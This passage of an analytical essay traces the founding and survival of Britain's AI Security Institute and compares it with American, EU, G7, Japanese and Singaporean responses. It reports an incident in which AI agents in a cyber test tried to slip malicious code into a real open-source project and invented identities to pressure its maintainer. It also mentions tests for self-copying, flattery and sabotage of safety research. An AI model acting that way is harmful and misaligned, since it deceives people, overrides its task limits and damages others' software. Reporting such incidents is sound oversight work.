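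On 1 November, during the Bletchley Park summit, the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a long-established scientific agency in the commerce department. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the new institute would evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and also write guidance on labelling AI-generated content and preventing discrimination. Like the British institute, it had no regulatory powers.

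The American institute started slowly. It had no director until February 2024, when the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, introduced Elizabeth Kelly. In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS on 31 July, Kelly was still looking forward to testing models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August to give the institute access to their models. The British institute had reported in February that it was already testing models before release, so it was at least six months ahead.

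Britain also spent more than the United States, though perhaps not the ten times more that TIME reported. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists £100 million for the British institute until 2030 and $10 million for the American one for 2024–25. Spread evenly, the British money comes to about £15 million a year, roughly twice the American figure. Kelly's interviewer, Gregory Allen, thought the British budget was £50 million a year, which would be more than six times the American one. Even twice the American budget is a lot for a country with a much smaller economy and AI industry.

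### Europe, the G7, Japan and Singapore

The European Union had been working on its AI Act since 2021, originally planning to regulate uses of AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the makers of general-purpose systems. According to Ritchie and colleagues, negotiators later created a stricter category for models that might pose risks to society as a whole, initially defined as those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Only a handful of models qualified, but the threshold was a tenth of the American one. The Act passed in March 2024 and came into force that August. A new AI Office, set up with €46.5 million, would evaluate general-purpose models and enforce the rules on them.

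The G7 began its Hiroshima process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, to bring its members' approaches to AI closer together. It produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies, published on the same day as Biden's order. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, said in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) that the code was "built heavily" on the companies' July promises. The process created no testing team. Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* describes how the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, later began collecting companies' reports on how they follow the code.

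Japan founded a safety institute in February 2024. Singapore made its Digital Trust Centre its safety institute. The centre had received $37 million in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. According to Mondaq's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way*, a legal commentary, Singapore had already launched a foundation in June 2023 to develop open-source tools for testing whether people were using AI responsibly.

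| | Main response | Date | Money | Tests of unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Testing institute | November 2023 | £100 million until 2030 | Under way by February 2024 |
| United States | Company promises, executive order, testing and standards institute | July to November 2023 | $10 million for 2024–25 | Access agreements in August 2024 |
| European Union | Binding law and a regulator | March 2024 | €46.5 million to set up the regulator | Evaluations planned, early access unclear |
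| G7 | Voluntary code | Begun May 2023, published October 2023 | No new body to fund | Left to companies |
| Japan | Testing and standards institute | February 2024 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Singapore | New role for an existing centre | May 2024 | $37 million in 2022, later funding unclear | Later partnerships with AI companies, details unclear |

### Who planned an institute first

Sunak announced the British institute six days before the Americans announced theirs, and some people at the summit suspected the timing was no coincidence. Nigel Toon, chief executive of the British chip company Graphcore, told the New Straits Times (2023) it was "fascinating" that the American announcement came just after Britain's. The Spectator (2023) reported that Sunak had proposed a single institute. If so, the American announcement was a defeat for him, although he publicly welcomed it.

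Officials had a different explanation. Bloomberg News' *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) quotes an unnamed British official as saying that Washington had told London about its plan months earlier and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. An American official added that the two governments had worked closely on it. Both officials had good reason to play down any quarrel. But the British official passed up a chance to claim that the Americans had copied Britain, which makes the account somewhat more believable.

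"Months" before 2 November means early September at the latest, well before Sunak announced his institute. But the Taskforce had publicly been a safety project since June, with a promise of access to models. In July the White House mentioned its forthcoming executive order but not an institute. So the Americans probably planned theirs before Sunak announced his, but after he had redirected the Taskforce. They could have copied the British, or the two allies could have worked out the idea together.

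American officials traced their institute to the executive order. Kelly called the order, which she had helped to write, part of the institute's "origin story", and Raimondo (2023) said in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* that the institute would carry out the order's priorities. NIST had also published a framework for managing AI risks before Sunak took an interest in them. The American government would therefore very likely have given NIST some work on testing advanced models whatever Britain did. Britain had more influence on the institute's name, its announcement at Bletchley Park and perhaps the decision to create a separate institute.

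The rivalry was mostly over attention. Raimondo told the summit that countries had to solve global problems together but that "we will compete as nations". Harris's staff were pleased with the coverage of her speech. Sunak had little to bargain with, since investment in Britain's AI industry the year before was less than a tenth of the American total. Competition may have helped the summit by giving the Americans a reason to bring something substantial.

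### Copies and independent cases

Araujo and colleagues argue that the British process that led to Bletchley Park heavily influenced the American and Japanese institutes, and they say Singapore followed the same model. These institutes may be results of Britain's actions, so they are poor evidence that such an institute would have appeared without Britain.

Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. In the 1880s Edward Tylor compared customs across hundreds of societies, looking for general laws. Francis Galton objected that some of the societies might have borrowed customs from each other, in which case Tylor was counting the same evidence several times.

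Britain and the five other responses make six cases, which by Fearon's arithmetic leaves one degree of freedom with four explanatory factors (6 − 4 − 1). But the Japanese and Singaporean institutes followed Britain's model, and the G7 code drew on the American promises. Excluding these three because of copying leaves three cases and −2 degrees of freedom (3 − 4 − 1). Britain and the United States were also both members of the G7, so the G7 was never a separate case.

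Comparing Britain with other governments can show only whether Sunak, Hogarth, the advisers and the British calendar together made a difference. Because all of these were present only in Britain, even six independent cases would not have been enough to separate Sunak's influence from Hogarth's.

A government that copied Britain might have built something of its own if Britain had not acted first. This is fairly plausible for Singapore, which had already worked on testing tools. Japan had already put AI on the G7's agenda, but this is weaker evidence because a code of conduct like the G7's needs far fewer technical staff than a testing institute.

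The safest evidence of how other governments responded independently of Britain is what they had begun before Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023. By then the White House had met AI companies, the G7 had begun its Hiroshima process and European politicians had been writing an AI law for two years. None of these efforts included China or a government team testing unreleased models.

### What would have happened without Britain

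Some government would almost certainly have acted on frontier AI in 2023. Biden's staff were already negotiating with the AI companies, and the European Parliament was extending its law to general-purpose models. The promises the companies made in the American talks covered biological and cyber risks, so severe dangers would have been on the agenda even if Sunak had spent the year on something else. Without him, Britain would still have belonged to the G7 and could easily have adopted its code.

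No other government is known to have been preparing a summit that included China. The G7 excluded China by design. The United States had cut off China's supply of advanced chips in October 2022, which made Washington an awkward host. On 1 November, Harris announced that 31 countries had joined an American declaration on military AI, and China was not listed among them. Kelly later described the network of safety institutes as a place for "trusted allies and partners".

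The United Nations was the best alternative because China was already a member. China and Western governments had discussed AI at the UN Security Council in July 2023, in a meeting that Britain chaired, although The Guardian's *Sunak, Musk and AI* called Bletchley Park the first time they had met to discuss AI safety. In March 2024 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an American-led resolution on AI, with China among its more than 120 sponsors. America and China would therefore probably have endorsed some text on AI within a few months of November 2023 even without the summit, although goodwill from Bletchley may have made the resolution easier to agree. They would have been much less likely to endorse a warning of catastrophic harm.

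France might eventually have brought the two countries together. It hosted the February 2025 summit, where China signed the joint statement, but it got the role of host at Bletchley Park and gave innovation more weight than Britain had. Without the earlier summits, a French one would probably have come even later, and safety might have been only one of many items on its agenda.

No other government had a technical testing body in November 2023, or seems to have been close to having one. Britain's Taskforce already had researchers at work when the Americans announced their institute. NIST had the scientific tradition and the executive order, so the United States would probably have had a small testing team by late 2024 or 2025 even without a British example. That team might have taken longer to set up without British help, because Kelly's staff used tests and software that the British institute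 had developed. The British combination of people and circumstances seems to have brought government testing forward by roughly a year and given it a good deal more money.

Britain won the first promise of early access to models, although it had fewer natural advantages here than for any other outcome. Most of the companies were American, and the White House had far more power over them. The companies had promised Biden outside testing in July 2023, and Kelly cited those promises as a basis for the tests she was planning. Washington therefore had its own route to access, and the companies' reluctance does not explain the American delay. Allen recalled wondering, when the companies made their promises, who in the American government was qualified to test anything. Britain got access first largely because it asked early and was hiring people who could use it.

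A government without a sympathetic leader can also change course when a sufficiently alarming model appears. President Trump rescinded Biden's reporting requirement on his first day back in office in 2025. In 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos appeared, he ordered voluntary government oversight of the most capable models, which CIO Dive, a trade publication, called a "striking about-face". The order came more than two years after Britain began testing models before their release.

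## What happened after the founders left

Britain's lead in testing could easily have ended in July 2024, when Sunak lost office. His defeat is a fairly clean test of whether the Institute needed him, because voters removed him for reasons unrelated to its work. Jones and Olken studied leaders who died of heart attacks for the same reason, since those deaths were unrelated to the outcomes being measured. If the Institute had depended on Sunak's support, its money, staff or access to models should have shrunk soon after he left.

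What happened after the founders left is evidence of what the Institute needed to survive, which can differ from what it needed to get started. For example, Sunak could have been essential to creating the Institute in 2023 even if it no longer depended on him a year later.

The Institute was tested only by the departure of Rishi Sunak, its political sponsor, and some of his advisers. De Zoete left Downing Street in July 2024 and Rajkumar left the civil service in August. Most of the people who ran the Institute stayed, including Hogarth as chair, Ollie Ilott as director and Jade Leung as chief technology officer.

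### Labour in office

Labour fought the 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, who had mocked Sunak for not legislating, became technology secretary. More than two years later, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out that the Institute still had no legal power to make companies share their models.

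Labour did not give the Institute its own legal footing either. The Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, describes itself as a directorate of the technology department, so ministers could merge or close it without a vote in Parliament. The department had already absorbed the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

Starmer's ministers were more interested in growth. *The silent coup*, a *New Statesman* investigation (Dunn, 2026), traces their enthusiasm for AI to a cabinet meeting in November 2024 at which Demis Hassabis spoke. Ministers had spent their first months discovering how little money there was. Simon Case, then the most senior civil servant, recalled that the presentations made them see AI as "the way out of this problem". Kyle later described AI as a £45 billion jackpot for the public sector. In June 2025 the government set aside £2 billion for an AI plan that Clifford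 had drawn up.

These priorities were close to the Taskforce's original ones in April 2023. A government with the same priorities that spring might never have moved the Taskforce's money to safety. Yet Starmer's ministers let the Institute carry on, because keeping a team takes much less effort than creating one.

| Date | Prime minister | Director | Models examined so far | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
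| May 2024 | Sunak | Ilott | – | £100 million until 2030 |
| November 2024 | Starmer | Ilott | 16 | – |
| December 2025 | Starmer | Adam Beaumont | – | Share of £200 million |
| November 2026 | Burnham | De Zoete and Nate Burnikell | More than 30 | Share of a further £500 million |

The later funding figures are hard to interpret because the Institute's own share may be only a small part of each sum. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) assigns the £500 million from the latest Budget to frontier AI testing, AI-based cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The £200 million came from the previous spending review. Bloomberg nevertheless considered the Institute the best-funded government-backed body in the field in September 2026. The research fund it runs with outside partners had reached £27 million and chosen 60 projects by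 February 2026.

Staff numbers are also hard to follow. The Institute had more than 30 researchers in May 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri praised its recruitment in November 2026 but gave no total. There is no sign in these figures that the Institute shrank after Sunak left.

His defeat was a mild test, however, because Labour had supported testing since 2023 and objected mainly that it was voluntary.

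### A new name

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The same month, Britain and the United States refused to sign the joint statement of the AI summit in Paris. Rachovitsa regards both decisions as a sharp turn away from safety to match President Trump's priorities. She argues that the Institute now deals only with security, which means protecting AI systems from attackers, while safety also covers unintended harm. She noticed that the Institute had changed "societal impacts" to "societal resilience" in its public material and had dropped references to unequal outcomes and public accountability.

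She is right that the government lost interest in some harms, particularly discrimination. But the Institute kept studying many dangers that have nothing to do with outside attackers. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a test, published two months after the renaming, of whether models can copy themselves. Later entries cover chatbots that misinform voters, models that flatter their users, and whether a model would sabotage research into AI safety. Loss of human control, one of the three dangers Hogarth's team chose in 2023, was still on the list in 2026.

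The refusal to sign in Paris is weaker evidence of a retreat. The statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and a government could reject it while still worrying about biological weapons. The new name probably also made the work easier to defend to a White House that disliked the word "safety" and to British ministers who wanted growth.

### A harder test in Washington

The next American administration was much less friendly to its institute. Trump revoked the executive order that the institute's officials had described as its origin, and in June 2025 his administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Rachovitsa, its parent agency told partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. The Americans did not take part in two rounds of joint testing by the international network of institutes,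 which Britain helped to lead. The head of South Korea's institute responded that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

The American body survived all the same. In July 2026 it and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it less capable at cyberattacks than the leading American models. By then the American government was also running a classified testing programme, according to CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations.

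So a testing institute can lose its founder, its founding order and its name, and still have work to do. This makes the British institute's survival less remarkable, and suggests that different kinds of government find such a body useful. The comparison isn't perfect, because the American institute had worked with the British one since April 2024 and used its software. The American institute also lost more of its original mission. Britain's fared better, but its ministers had never opposed it.

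### Early access to Mythos

The Institute's best-known success came almost two years after Sunak's defeat. In spring 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) and CEPA both describe the Institute as the only non-American body to which Anthropic gave early access. Cavanaugh was not a detached observer, because he was a fellow at GovAI, which has trained some of the Institute's staff.

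CEPA reports that the Institute published its findings within a week and warned that Mythos could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. The Institute's own, more cautious summary describes continued improvement in exercises where a hacker has to find hidden pieces of text, and significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. Success in a simulation is worrying, but it does not prove that a model could shut down a power station.

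Britain's early start still mattered after the people who had arranged it were gone. The promise Sunak announced in June 2023 had no agreed meaning, and the Taskforce then had hardly anybody who could use it. By 2026 the Institute had simulations ready and years of experience with the company's earlier models. Another government asking for Mythos that spring would have had to build all this first.

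### Seventeen days without new models

In September 2026 Anthropic for the first time left the Institute out of pre-release testing, when it launched Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic had limited the model to a group of American organisations. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the Institute until American agencies had tested them.

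*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that "they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) names three affected models, all launched that week: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

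The White House soon reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that the companies could again share models with Britain before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access. The gap was longer for Anthropic's models, because the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September.

Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the Institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the American government was "very robust" because the two countries share intelligence. The partnership did not prevent the dispute, though it may have helped to end it. Britain's access had always depended on Washington not objecting. Biden never objected, so few people had reason to notice this in 2023. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Trump administration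 was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Labour's promised law might not have helped much. It could have required companies to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but a company facing a conflict between that law and a White House request could have delayed its British launch, leaving both the Institute and the public without access to the model. A legal duty would be more useful if a company lost interest in cooperating.

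The Institute had had its own accident that summer. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes how AI agents in a routine test tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agents, which ran on Anthropic and OpenAI models, then invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The Institute disclosed this in August and on 1 October announced tighter security for its tests. The White House gave a different reason for its request, but a company sharing a dangerous model would want to know that the recipient could contain it.

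### Why it lasted

Bradley attributes the Institute's success to "political will early on, freedom to operate, funding, and attracting top talent". The early political will came mainly from Sunak, and other things have sustained the Institute since.

One is that the Institute is useful to the companies. CEPA reports that the Institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have let people use the model to develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before its release in 2025. This partly answers TIME's earlier complaint that the Institute had not shown that its tests made any model safer. The companies get expert testers with access to state secrets, and they can tell customers and politicians that an outside body has examined their models. Google DeepMind extended its partnership with the Institute in December 2025, and Microsoft signed one in May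 2026.

Ministers had a security reason to keep funding the Institute. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre on using AI for defence, which is easy to justify even to a minister who isn't concerned about human extinction. The case for funding grew stronger as attacks increased. Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, told MPs that the centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

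The institute's staff also help protect it from closure. Few people know how to test these models, and a government that dispersed the team could not quickly replace it. Closing the institute would inconvenience Britain's allies too, because several other countries' institutes use Inspect, its testing software.

The institute's lack of legal powers also helped it politically. Companies had nothing to fear from it, supporters of regulation could regard it as a first step, and ministers pursuing growth gave up very little. The institute's original £100 million was a twentieth of what Starmer's government set aside for its AI plan. The lack of powers that left the institute's access vulnerable in September 2026 may therefore also explain why it had so few opponents. A regulator that had delayed a popular product might have fared worse under a government seeking growth.

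### The return of de Zoete

Labour brought de Zoete back in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on AI and investment in the technology department. His job was to attract investors and help British technology companies grow. The department told Trendall that it had followed the recruitment rules, but did not say whether it had advertised the post or considered anybody else. Josh Simons, a Labour MP who had recently been a minister, called de Zoete "exactly what we need more of". According to the UK government's biography of de Zoete, that job ended in August 2026 and he is now director of the Institute.

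De Zoete and Nate Burnikell appear to share the leadership, since both have the title of director in the heading of *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnikell was the Taskforce's head of safety in 2023.

Others from that year also held senior posts by autumn 2026. Ilott, the Taskforce's first director, took charge in August of a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, separate from Hogarth's despite the name, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Leung, who had joined in October 2023, was both the Institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would leave both full-time roles at the end of September, for personal reasons, and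 become the Institute's vice-chair.

Labour gave Hogarth a new term as chair from February 2025, so he stayed at least seven months after Sunak left office. His present role is less clear, because the announcement of Leung's appointment does not include the name of the chair she would serve under. The Institute's later record is therefore not safe evidence of how it managed without him.

De Zoete's absence is more informative, because it shows that the Institute could survive without him. He was out of government for about 20 months, apart from some work on a health service plan. During that time the Institute changed directors, published a review of two years of evaluations and kept its access to models. When it tested the first Mythos model, he was back in government, but only as an investment adviser.

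De Zoete may have mattered more at the beginning than his official biography suggests. Dunn writes that soon after arriving in Downing Street, de Zoete told Case that OpenAI and Anthropic executives had warned the White House that they did not fully understand their own models. De Zoete then arranged the same briefing for the British government. If Dunn is right, de Zoete helped bring about the conversations that alarmed Sunak, and may well have been indispensable in 2023. But Dunn dates his arrival to 2022, while according to the official biography he advised Sunak from 2023, and most of Dunn's sources are anonymous.

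His return is partly encouraging. Labour ministers gave senior work to Sunak's former adviser, so they evidently did not see the Institute as a Conservative project. He also already knew the companies and the civil service, which was a sensible reason to choose him.

So far the Institute looks quite dependent on a small group, though not on any one person. In its third year, people from 2023 still held most of the important positions. An institution with more depth would have had more candidates for them by then, and would not have needed its chief technology officer to hold a second full-time job in Downing Street. The Institute has managed for a time without each of several founders, but never without all of them at once. If AI companies hired several of them in the same year, or if a future government wanted to start afresh, the Institute's access and reputation could suffer quickly.

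### From safety to impact, and back

The summits have fared worse than the Institute. Their agenda had already widened at Seoul in May 2024, and neither the "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025 nor the "AI Impact Summit" in India a year later had "safety" in its title. Yoshua Bengio's scientific report continued, however, with more than 100 experts and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 governments.

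The international network of institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. Rachovitsa reported in November 2025 that its members had rejected a British and American proposal to rename it, but by February 2026 it was calling itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Each host chose the subject of its own summit, as Sunak had. Because the summits moved from country to country, they had no permanent staff to defend their original purpose, whereas the Institute had paid staff and a government department behind it. Safety therefore seems to have depended on Sunak, or on a host who shared his concerns, both to become the summits' main subject and to remain so.

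In November 2026 another British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read the Liaison Committee, a panel of senior MPs, parts of a letter from the Institute's directors. They had written to him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI's abilities might advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham called the Institute "a global asset" and credited Sunak with founding it, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

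Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so he will not have to choose whom to invite, as Sunak did. He had spoken to Hassabis and Dario Amodei two days before the hearing and planned to speak to Sam Altman. All three had come to Downing Street in May 2023.

Burnham's response is evidence that the Institute can now raise the alarm without a sponsor who was already worried. It is weaker evidence that a Labour prime minister would have done what Sunak did, because Burnham had a team of government researchers to warn him and a British summit to imitate, and nobody in office in May 2023 had either. His proposals include checks by independent experts, possibly working inside the companies. He asked the companies to cooperate with the Institute, but did not announce a law requiring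 them to.
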